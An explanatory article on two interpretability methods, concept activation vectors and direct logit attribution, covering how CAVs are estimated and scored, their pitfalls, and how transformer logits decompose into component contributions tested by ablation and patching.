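# Concept activation vectors and direct logit attribution: how they explain model behaviour and what each can establish

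## Activations, logits and the questions an explanation can answer

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) and direct logit attribution (DLA) are two methods for explaining a neural network's output using its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A CAV represents a human concept, such as "striped", as a direction in the space of activations. An analyst then measures how a prediction changes when the activations shift in that direction. DLA applies to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It splits the score, or logit, that a model gives to a possible next word into the amounts that individual parts of the model contribute.

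CAVs come from image classification. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2018. DLA has no single founding paper. It grew out of work on transformer language models between 2020 and 2022, starting with the "logit lens" of 2020, which reads a model's half-finished computation as though it were the final one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) then described the transformer as a sum of parts, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the small language model GPT-2. Both methods are still used. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, examined whether automatic graders of spoken English respond to a candidate's first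 language, gender or age. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, used DLA to look for the parts of a language model through which a user's request outweighs a conflicting instruction from the system's operator.

### Activations and logits

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A layer's activation is the list it computes for a given input. Labroo and colleagues examined layers whose activations contain between 20 and 2,048 numbers. A list of 20 numbers defines a point in 20-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, which is why researchers treat activations as vectors. The examples below use two dimensions, which are enough to show the geometry.

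The network's last step produces logits, the raw scores from which it derives its answer. An image classifier computes one logit for each class, such as zebra, horse or fire engine. A language model computes one for each token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others.

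The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If one token has a logit of 5 and another has a logit of 3, the difference is 2, and the first token is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. Wang and colleagues used this measure to study how a model fills in a missing name. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", so they subtracted the logit of "John" from that of "Mary". A part of the model that promotes names in general raises both logits equally, so it doesn't change the difference.

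### Dot products, linear classifiers and gradients

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (3, 4) · (2, 3) = 6 + 12 = 18. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

A linear classifier sorts vectors into two groups with one dot product. It uses a weight vector w and an offset b to give each activation h a score, w · h + b, and assigns h to the first group if the score is above zero. If w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the activation (2, 3) scores 18 − 10 = 8 and falls in the first group, while (1, 1) scores 7 − 10 = −3 and falls in the second. The points that score exactly zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface, or hyperplane, in more.

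The weight vector, (3, 4), is perpendicular to this boundary. A step of (4, −3) along the boundary changes the score by 12 − 12 = 0, whereas a step in the direction of (3, 4) raises the score more than any other step of the same length. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one in the same direction. If the first group contains activations from striped images and the second contains activations from other images, this perpendicular vector is the CAV for stripes.

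The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation has one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when that number increases slightly and the later layers are recomputed. Suppose the zebra logit has the gradient (3, −1) at the activation (2, 3). Adding 0.1 to the first number then raises the logit by about 0.3. The rate in any other direction is the dot product of the gradient with a vector of length one in that direction. Along (0.6, 0.8), the rate is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so a step of length 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.1. These figures are approximate because the later layers are not linear. The gradient is accurate only very close to the activation where it was computed, and it changes from one photograph to another.

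### The transformer as a running sum

A transformer language model starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token. Every layer then adds another vector to the one at each position. Attention heads move information between positions, and a head at a given position can read only from that position and earlier ones. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which some papers call feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately.

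Elhage and colleagues describe the running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; heads and MLP layers read from it and add their outputs back to it. At any one position, the stream after the last layer is therefore a plain sum:

final residual stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Each term of this sum is a component. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. Its 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and embedding make 157 components.

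In the last step, the model applies the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. Immediately before this step, the model divides the stream by a single number, the normalisation scale, to keep the stream's size within bounds. In many recent models, the scale is the root mean square of the stream's entries, so it depends on every component.

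The terms in the sum are not independent. A head in layer 9 takes as input a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the heads in layers 1 to 8, so its own output depends on theirs. A component can therefore affect a logit by adding to the sum itself, by changing what later components add, or both.

### Encoding, dependence and route

Someone who asks why a model gave an answer may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

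When a classifier labels a photograph "zebra", one of its layers can encode stripes even if a small change in how striped the activations are has no effect on the zebra logit. A layer encodes stripes if the activations of striped and unstriped images differ in some recoverable way, and a linear classifier that sorts unseen images correctly is good evidence that they do. In the example above, the concept direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient was (3, −1), so a small shift towards "striped" changed the zebra logit. If the gradient had been (4, −3), the dot product would have been 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The linear classifier would have separated the two groups just as well, but a small shift towards "striped" from that photograph's activations would have left the logit unchanged.

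A probe is any classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between activations and labels. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the purpose of CAV methods as addressing the gap between what an analyst can decode and what the model uses. This gap has practical consequences in the speaking test. A system that processes a recording may well encode the candidate's accent, which is not unfair in itself, but it becomes a concern if accent affects the mark, which should depend only on ability.

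The remaining question is which component an effect passes through to reach the output. The sentence about Mary and John is the better example here. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to", while the name "Mary" stands near the beginning, so at least one attention head has to carry information forward. Wang and colleagues set out a procedure that would suffice for the task: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Different components might carry out these steps. The head that writes "Mary" into the residual stream need not be the head that detected the repetition of "John", and both could be called responsible for the answer. According to Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, researchers who measure direct contributions give credit to the last component to write to the logit, while those who swap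 activations between prompts can give credit to the source.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

The vocabulary for such cases comes from the study of causation. An example is a graph with three nodes, where A is a component, B is a later component that uses A's output, and Y is a logit. Arrows run from A to B, from B to Y, and directly from A to Y.

Suppose A outputs 2, B outputs half of A's output, and Y is the sum of the two outputs. Then B outputs 1 and Y is 3. Now suppose we replace A's output with 0.

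- The total effect is the change in Y when everything downstream responds. B drops to 0 as well, and Y falls from 3 to 0, a change of −3.
- The direct effect is the change when B stays at its original value of 1. Y falls from 3 to 1, a change of −2.
- The indirect effect is the change when A keeps its original value of 2 and B alone takes the value it would have had after the replacement. Y falls from 3 to 2, a change of −1.

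The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because Y is a sum, and they would not if Y were the product of A and B. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies these definitions to language models and shows that a transformer's logits are sums of this kind as long as the normalisation scale stays fixed. It also notes that, because of the architecture, only a component at the position where the model makes its prediction can have a direct effect on that prediction. Anything a head writes at the position of "Mary" has to pass through a later attention head to reach the end of the sentence.

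DLA measures a component's direct effect on the logits, while removing the component and letting the rest of the network respond measures its total effect. Researchers define "direct" differently. When Wang and colleagues traced which heads act directly on the logits, they counted routes through MLP layers as direct and excluded only those through other attention heads. McGrath and colleagues exclude routes through MLP layers as well, by holding those layers fixed.

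### Ablation and activation patching

To measure a component's total effect, one has to replace its output with something else, which is called ablation. The choice of replacement partly determines what question the measurement answers.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest option, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant, and removing it disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the current input.

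Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the set must be chosen carefully. In the sentences Wang and colleagues studied, one name always occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the signal that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, using one sentence template at a time to preserve grammatical information.

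Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The replacement is therefore a value that occurs in the model, but the result depends on which input is used. McGrath and colleagues drew their replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the input to compare against. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the overwritten activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify activations that carry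 information about the sentence's language. Because patching detects only differences between the two runs, it misses a component that does the same thing in both, such as one that registers only that a place name should follow.

The direction of the swap also matters. The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the "corrupted" prompt is an altered version of it. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree. If a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B supply it with correct inputs, restoring A alone in the corrupted run does not restore the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks it. If C needs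 a correct input from only one of them, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no harm because B still supplies a correct input.

In *PatchLens*, which presents an interface that lets non-experts run such experiments, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) divide the field's techniques into observational ones, which read a model's internal state without altering it, and interventional ones, which change an activation and measure the effect on the output. CAVs and DLA don't fit neatly into this division. Fitting a linear classifier to activations and reading off what a component adds to a logit are both observational, but the gradient used with a CAV predicts the effect of a very small intervention without carrying it out. Ablation and patching make larger changes to activations, so researchers use them to check what CAVs and DLA suggest.

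## Learning a concept direction from examples

To build a CAV for "striped", an analyst needs a trained network, a concept set of striped images and a comparison set of other images. The network does not change. The analyst works with the activations of one layer, so the resulting direction belongs only to that layer.

### From images to activations

The analyst first chooses a layer. No rule determines which one, and Kim and colleagues computed CAVs for the same concept in every layer of one image classifier. The analyst then collects the concept set, whose images need not show one of the network's classes or come from its training data. For example, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures of arms from a search engine to test whether a classifier associates dumbbells with arms. The comparison set usually consists of random images, but it can instead contain images of a rival concept. A later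 section covers how this choice changes what the direction represents.

Next, the analyst runs every image through the network and records the chosen layer's activations. A convolutional network processes an image as a grid of positions, and the layer computes a separate list of numbers for each one. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. Kim and colleagues flatten such a grid into a single vector, which would have 100,352 numbers for this layer. Each position keeps its own entries in the vector, so a CAV can weight stripes on the left of an image differently from stripes on the right.

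The last step is to fit a direction to the two sets of vectors, and researchers do this in several ways.

### The estimators and what they cost

Kim and colleagues use the weight vector w of a linear classifier, as in the earlier example with (3, 4). According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original software uses a support vector machine (SVM) by default. Give each image i the label tᵢ = +1 if it belongs to the concept set and −1 if it belongs to the comparison set, and let hᵢ be its activation. With n images in total, the SVM chooses w and b to minimise

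(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w · hᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖

The first term is zero for an image on the correct side of the boundary with a score of magnitude at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score falls short. The second term penalises long weight vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When several boundaries separate the sets, the SVM favours the one with the widest gap on either side.

Logistic regression turns the same kind of score into a probability,

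P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and chooses the w and b that make the actual labels most probable, usually with a similar penalty on the length of w.

The difference of means requires no classifier. If m_c is the average activation of the concept set and m_r is the average of the comparison set, then

v = m_c − m_r

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022; published at the ICLR conference in 2025) call this vector PatternCAV in *Navigating Neural Space*. They derive it with a regression that predicts each number in the activation from the label, the reverse of what a classifier does. With a yes-or-no label, the best prediction for each number is its average in the set with that label, and the slope is the difference between the two averages.

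Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the average of all the images instead:

v = m_c − m_all

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas. Because m_all is a weighted average of m_c and m_r, the FastCAV vector equals the difference of means multiplied by the comparison set's share of the images. When the two sets are the same size, the FastCAV vector is half as long as the difference of means. Both vectors point in the same direction, so evidence about one direction also applies to the other.

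Averaging takes considerably less computation than fitting an SVM. It needs about n × d operations for n images and d numbers per activation, while an exact SVM solution needs on the order of max(n, d) × min(n, d)². For 120 images in the ResNet50 layer, that is about 12 million operations against 1.4 billion. In practice, researchers approximate the SVM with repeated passes through the data, each taking about n × d operations. Schmalwasser and colleagues timed this faster version against FastCAV and found FastCAV 46.4 times as fast on average. In the ResNet50 layer, FastCAV took 0.3 seconds per CAV and the SVM took 13.8. In a layer of another classifier, RegNetY, where each activation has more than a million numbers, they took 6.1 and 312 seconds. The time saved matters because an analysis may need hundreds of CAVs, one for each combination of concept, layer and random comparison set.

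### What held-out accuracy shows

When activations contain 100,352 numbers, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of 60 images that it trains on, whatever the images show. Kim and colleagues note that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV. The classifier's accuracy is therefore informative only on images not used for training. They held out a test set one third the size of the training set.

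High held-out accuracy means that new examples of the two kinds tend to fall on different sides of a flat boundary in that layer. Kim and colleagues found high accuracy for colours throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and other complex concepts increased in later layers. They treat these accuracies as a lower bound on where the network learns each concept. A linear classifier can miss information that a layer stores in another form.

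Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked CAV accuracy while a ResNet50 trained, computing CAVs for a collection of textures in four layers after each pass through the training data. Accuracy on the textures jumped when the network's accuracy on its own task did. The ranking of textures also changed with depth: "wave" was the easiest texture to separate at the end of the first block of layers but only the 32nd easiest at the end of the last. These measurements support the conclusion that textures become easier to separate as the network improves. The researchers make the stronger suggestion that the network learns to use relevant concepts for its predictions, but a network could learn to separate textures that have no effect on its answers.

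High classifier accuracy does not by itself show that a network learned a concept in training. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of the disease. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5, using two Gleason scores that describe how abnormal the tumour tissue looks. The network's inputs included both scores but not the grade. Linear classifiers recovered the grade from the last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy, and Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But a layer that did little more than pass on the two scores might allow similar accuracy. Fitting the same classifiers to the raw inputs, or to the activations of an untrained network, would show how much training had contributed.

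Held-out accuracy also doesn't show which difference between the sets the classifier relies on. If the images of striped animals often include grass, for example, the classifier may rely on the grass instead of the stripes. Even if the two sets differ only in the concept, accuracy doesn't establish that the CAV points in the direction the activations move when the concept changes.

### Separating two sets and following the concept

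Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers and follows the rule

h = y(1, 0) + n(1, 1)

where y is 1 for a striped image and 0 for a plain one, and n is the brightness of the background, which is unrelated to stripes. Adding stripes moves the activation by (1, 0). Extra brightness moves it by (1, 1). Four images are enough to compare the estimators.

| Image | Brightness n | Activation | Score along (1, −1) | Score along (1, 0) |
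|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Striped | 3 | (4, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| Plain | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |

An SVM that separates these images with the widest possible gap has the direction (1, −1). Its score is (y + n) − n = y, so the brightness n cancels out and the score equals the stripe value y. The striped images have an average activation of (2.5, 1.5) and the plain ones (1.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (1, 0). This is exactly the direction in which stripes move the activation, but it makes a poor detector. With a threshold of 2, halfway between the two averages, it classifies only two of the four images correctly.

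If the zebra logit has the gradient (1, 2), its sensitivity, or rate of change, is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = +1 along (1, 0) and 1 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1 along (1, −1). Scaling the second vector to length one changes the sensitivity to about −0.7 but not its sign. An analyst who used the first vector would report that stripes count towards "zebra", while one who used the second, with the same network and images, would report that they count against it.

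The negative result comes from brightness. A step of (1, −1) adds two units of stripes and removes one unit of brightness, because 2(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). Each unit of stripes raises the logit by 1 and each unit of brightness raises it by 3, so the step changes the logit by 2 − 3 = −1. Adding stripes without changing brightness would raise the logit.

Pahde and colleagues take this argument from brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on recordings and are tempted to read the weights as a map of the relevant activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguished a filter, which extracts a signal from data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. A filter's weights also depend on "distractors", meaning noise and unrelated signals. In the example, the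 second number in the activation contains no information about stripes when n is independent of them. The classifier still gives it a weight of −1, because subtracting it removes the brightness from the first number.

How far the two directions diverge depends on the shape of the noise. Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse this through Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, whose direction is

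w = Σ⁻¹(m_c − m_r)

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how widely the activations spread and which numbers vary together. If the spread is the same in every direction, Σ affects only the length of w, so the discriminant points in the same direction as the difference of means. If some directions are noisier than others, the discriminant gives them less weight. Suppose both numbers in the example also contain independent noise with the same variance as n. The Fisher direction is then (2, −1), and the sensitivity is 2 − 2 = 0. The direction approaches (1, −1) as this extra noise shrinks, making the sensitivity negative, and (1, 0) as the noise grows, making the sensitivity positive. The reported effect of stripes therefore changes sign with the noise, even though the logit's gradient and the true effect of stripes stay fixed.

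Units of measurement cause a similar problem. Pahde and colleagues show that multiplying one number in the activation by 1,000 also multiplies the corresponding entry in the difference of means by 1,000, which matches the change in the real displacement. In logistic regression without a penalty, the corresponding weight becomes 1,000 times smaller, because a smaller weight now produces the same score. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces the discrepancy, but the researchers note that analysts commonly skip this step.

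The difference of means fails when the unrelated quantity varies with the concept. Suppose the brightness n rises by 1 whenever stripes are present, perhaps because the photographers took the striped pictures in stronger light. The striped activations are then (2, 1) and (5, 4), and the difference of means is (2, 1). Its sensitivity is 2 + 2 = 4, with 1 coming from stripes and 3 from brightness. The direction (1, −1) still gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which match the presence of stripes exactly. But the sensitivity along it is still −1, whereas the effect of stripes is 1.

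The vector (2, 1) is correct if stripes themselves brighten an image, since it then describes the total change they produce, but it mixes two causes if the striped pictures are brighter only because of how someone collected them. The activations are the same in both cases, so the analyst needs another test, such as editing the stripes in an image while leaving everything else unchanged.

### Tests where the concept direction is known

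Pahde and colleagues created such edited pairs. They used three datasets:

- For skin lesions, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the images labelled melanoma, so that a network could learn the timestamp as a shortcut.
- For hand X-rays, from which a network estimates a child's age, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group.
- For synthetic birds, they gave each of ten classes one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose the other parts at random.

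They trained three types of image classifier (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0) on each dataset. For each pair of images with and without the concept, they subtracted one activation from the other to get the true displacement. They computed its cosine similarity with each CAV, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true displacement than the SVM direction was, in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM direction separated the sets better, which is the same trade-off as in the four-image example.

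The choice of direction also affected how well the researchers could remove the shortcut. They continued training the networks with a penalty on the square of the logit's sensitivity along the CAV. If the CAV points the wrong way, the penalty suppresses something else and the shortcut remains. On lesion images that all carried a timestamp, the uncorrected VGG16 was 28% accurate. Correction raised this to 36% with the SVM direction and 69% with the difference of means. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 81% and 80% respectively.

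The advantage varied between tests. On brightened X-rays, ResNet18 reached 74% accuracy with a logistic regression CAV and 67% with the difference of means. On the lesion images, the difference of means raised ResNet18's accuracy from 54% to 73% but lowered it on clean images from 84% to 76%. For plasters already present in some lesion photographs, all the estimators gave similar accuracy, partly because two of the three networks depended little on the plasters to begin with.

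In the bird dataset, the irrelevant parts vary at random, as in the example with unrelated brightness, so the difference of means should do well. The experiment is less informative about concepts that tend to occur together, and Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. They recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present, because a detector benefits from cancelling noise.

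Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with the SVM on a wider range of networks, but without known concept directions. They used eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 48 textures, with 60 images of each texture for fitting and 60 for testing. In the seven networks where they could complete both calculations, average held-out accuracy was 82% to 95% for FastCAV and 81% to 93% for the SVM. FastCAV also varied less between random comparison sets.

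The two methods sometimes differ much more than they do on average. In one layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the SVM separated a concept with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with 55%, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the averages of the two sets were close together relative to the spread of the images, as in the four-image example. The methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases.

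Across all layers, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV was 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network. In the layers just before the final prediction, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe the directions as similar, and their recomputed sensitivity results for classes such as "ladybug" and "zebra" followed the same trends with both methods. But vectors this similar can still give sensitivities with opposite signs, as (1, 0) and (1, −1) did with a cosine similarity of 0.71. A quick check is to compute both CAVs for the concept in question and compare the signs of their sensitivities, since the conclusion depends on the estimator if the signs differ.

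### Concepts that no straight boundary separates

All these estimators represent a concept as one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that there is no particular reason to expect a network's activations to be arranged this way, since it isn't trained on the concept labels. In their example, a classifier distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last hidden layer has to allow straight boundaries between these classes, but tigers and zebras, which both have stripes, may lie far apart, so one direction may not capture the concept of stripes.

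If a layer represents zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate any one class from the other three. But no straight line separates the striped animals (zebras and tigers) from the plain ones (lions and cows). The difference of means gives no direction either, because both groups average (0, 0). A linear classifier's low accuracy would suggest that the layer doesn't encode stripes, even though the four clusters make striped and plain animals easy to tell apart.

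Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They start from a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is large when two activations are close together. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²), where γ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. The concept density at a point is

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, h′) over the concept set − average of κ(h, h′) over the comparison set

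With γ = 1 and one example at each corner, the density is about +0.48 at the zebra and tiger corners and −0.48 at the lion and cow corners. The concept activation region could be the set of points with positive density. Crabbé and van der Schaar usually define it with an SVM instead, to avoid comparing each new activation with every example. The SVM uses the same kernel, and its boundary can be curved.

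They tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. On held-out examples, the regions were substantially more accurate than linear classifiers, especially in later layers, which have fewer dimensions and so make it harder to separate two sets with a flat boundary. For the bird photographs, the regions had an average accuracy of 93% in the last hidden layer. A more flexible boundary can also fit chance features of the training examples, so it too needs to be tested on held-out data. On the digits, one kernel classified the training examples perfectly but did worse than the Gaussian kernel on new ones.

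Crabbé and van der Schaar also measure how a class relates to a concept by the share of the class's examples that fall inside the region. They compared this score and the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's examples with positive concept sensitivity, against the share in which people had marked the concept as present. The correlations were 1.00 for the region score and 0.60 for the TCAV score on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. They conclude that the region score reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully.

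The comparison favours the region score by design, because counting the examples inside an accurate region estimates how often the concept occurs. The TCAV score depends on how the logit responds to a change. Most crows are black, but a crow classifier might use beak shape rather than colour. A high region score for "black" would then describe the crows correctly but be wrong as an explanation of the prediction.

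Regions can also provide a direction for measuring sensitivity. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose using the gradient of the concept density at an activation, which points towards where the concept becomes more common, as a local CAV. In the four-animal example, the local CAV points towards (1, 1) near the zebras and towards (−1, −1) near the tigers, so the direction for "more striped" is opposite in these two parts of the layer. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, the local CAV is the same everywhere and equals the difference of means.

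## Measuring how a prediction responds to a concept direction

Kim and colleagues connect a CAV to a prediction by measuring how fast a class's logit changes as an activation moves along the CAV, then counting how often that change is positive for inputs in that class.

### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

Let h be the activation of an input x in the chosen layer, and let zₖ(h) be the logit of class k that the later layers compute from it. If v is the CAV with length one, the concept sensitivity of x is

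S(x) = limit of [zₖ(h + εv) − zₖ(h)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero = ∇zₖ(h) · v

Concept sensitivity is the directional derivative of the logit along the CAV. It was 1 in the first zebra example. Saliency maps, which shade each pixel of an image by its importance, often use the same kind of derivative, taken with respect to pixels. A saliency map describes a single image, and the viewer has to work out which concept the bright pixels represent. Concept sensitivity gives one number for a concept the analyst chose in advance.

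Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) extends this from one input to a class:

TCAV score = (number of class-k inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k inputs)

Wenkmann and Garreau read a score near 1 as a sign that the concept pushes inputs towards the class, a score near 0 as a sign that it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 as a sign of no consistent effect. However, Schnoor and colleagues point out that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a concept with no effect on the logit would score 0.

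### What counting signs gains and loses

Suppose a class has five inputs with sensitivities of 2.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −3.0. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8, but the mean sensitivity is −0.7 / 5 = −0.14. An analyst could conclude from the score that the concept usually supports the class, or from the mean that it slightly opposes the class on average. Both conclusions are correct because a small step along the CAV raises the logit for most inputs but lowers the average logit across all five.

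Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, explain that TCAV uses signs because nobody knows in advance what counts as a large sensitivity. The sign stays the same if all the logits double, and one photograph with an unusually steep gradient can't dominate the result. The score also has a fixed range, which makes it easy to read. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure based on magnitudes instead.

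Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, offers both. Its *Concept-based Interpretability* documentation defines the magnitude score as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. In the example this is 2.3 / 5.3, or 0.43, so the negative sensitivities slightly outweigh the positive ones.

Counting signs also makes the score depend heavily on inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. If a slightly different CAV changed the three values of 0.1 to −0.1, the TCAV score would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the 0 or 1 counted for each input with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A larger α makes the curve steeper, and a very large α gives the original score. The table uses α = 1 for illustration.

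| Summary of the five sensitivities | With three values of 0.1 | With three values of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mean sensitivity | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| Captum's magnitude score | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Smoothed score, α = 1 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

An experiment by Schrouff and colleagues shows what can happen when a score ignores the magnitude of the sensitivities. They trained a small network to tell whether a bar in an image was horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and colour was independent of orientation. The network classified every test image correctly without needing colour. Its activations still encoded colour, and the TCAV score for colour was statistically significant in two of the three layers, although the sensitivities were smaller than those for orientation. The signs of the sensitivities may well have been accurate, since a network can respond weakly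 but consistently to a concept that never changes its classifications. But someone who saw only the scores would judge colour and orientation to be similarly important.

They also note that the same sensitivity might raise a probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on how soon the curve flattens. Their alternative adds up the change between a baseline activation, such as that of a black image, and the actual one, then averages the results, keeping their magnitudes. With the black image as the baseline, colour no longer had a significant score. If the baseline is instead the actual activation minus λ times the concept direction v, the measure for one input becomes zₖ(h) − zₖ(h − λv). The method requires choosing a baseline, and different baselines give different values.

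### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train a relative CAV, using a classifier that separates one concept's images from the other's rather than from random images. With more than two concepts, they compare each one with the rest pooled together, such as stripes against dotted and meshed textures.

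The arithmetic is simplest for the difference of means. If m_C and m_D are the average activations of the two concept sets and m_r is the average of a random set, then

m_C − m_D = (m_C − m_r) − (m_D − m_r)

The relative direction is one concept's ordinary direction minus the other's, so before any scaling its sensitivity is the difference between their sensitivities. Suppose stripes have a sensitivity of −1 and dots have −3. The sensitivity for stripes relative to dots is then −1 − (−3) = +2, although adding stripes lowers the logit. A positive relative score can therefore mean that adding the concept raises the class logit, or only that it lowers the logit less than adding the other concept does. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends relative CAVs for finding which of several concepts is most relevant to a model, rather than whether a concept is relevant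 at all.

When a CAV is trained to separate examples of two concepts, swapping the two sets of examples reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity. The two concepts' scores then add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are zero, so a high score for one concept means a low score for the other.

### Stripes, aprons and ping-pong balls

Kim and colleagues first applied the method to two image classifiers, using relative scores in every layer of GoogleNet and in the last three layers of Inception V3. Many results matched common sense. Red was important for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". Arms scored higher than the other concepts tested for "dumbbell", which agreed with earlier work in which dumbbell images generated from a network included an arm holding the dumbbell.

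Other results pointed to bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For "ping-pong ball", the researchers compared concept sets for four racial groups and found a strong association with one of them, confirming an earlier observation by Stock and Cisse. The networks had not been trained to predict gender or race. The association with race was stronger in layers closer to the output, whereas stripes already influenced the zebra logit in earlier layers.

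These results show that the logits respond to the directions fitted to each concept set. They don't show how often the networks make mistakes because of gender or race. Measuring that would require comparing, for instance, how often the classifier wrongly detects an apron in photographs of women and of men. Agreement with common sense is also weak validation, because a plausible score can have another cause. For example, huskies may score highly for dogsleds because pictures of both contain snow. In one GoogleNet layer, "dotted" also scored highly for zebras, and the researchers discarded that result only because it failed the significance test described in the next section.

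One way to check a CAV is to rank images by how closely their activations align with it. In one experiment, the three pictures of stripes closest to a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the three pictures of neckties closest to a "model women" CAV all showed women. The rankings suggest that each CAV had picked up something related to its name, though for "CEO" it may have been business clothing.

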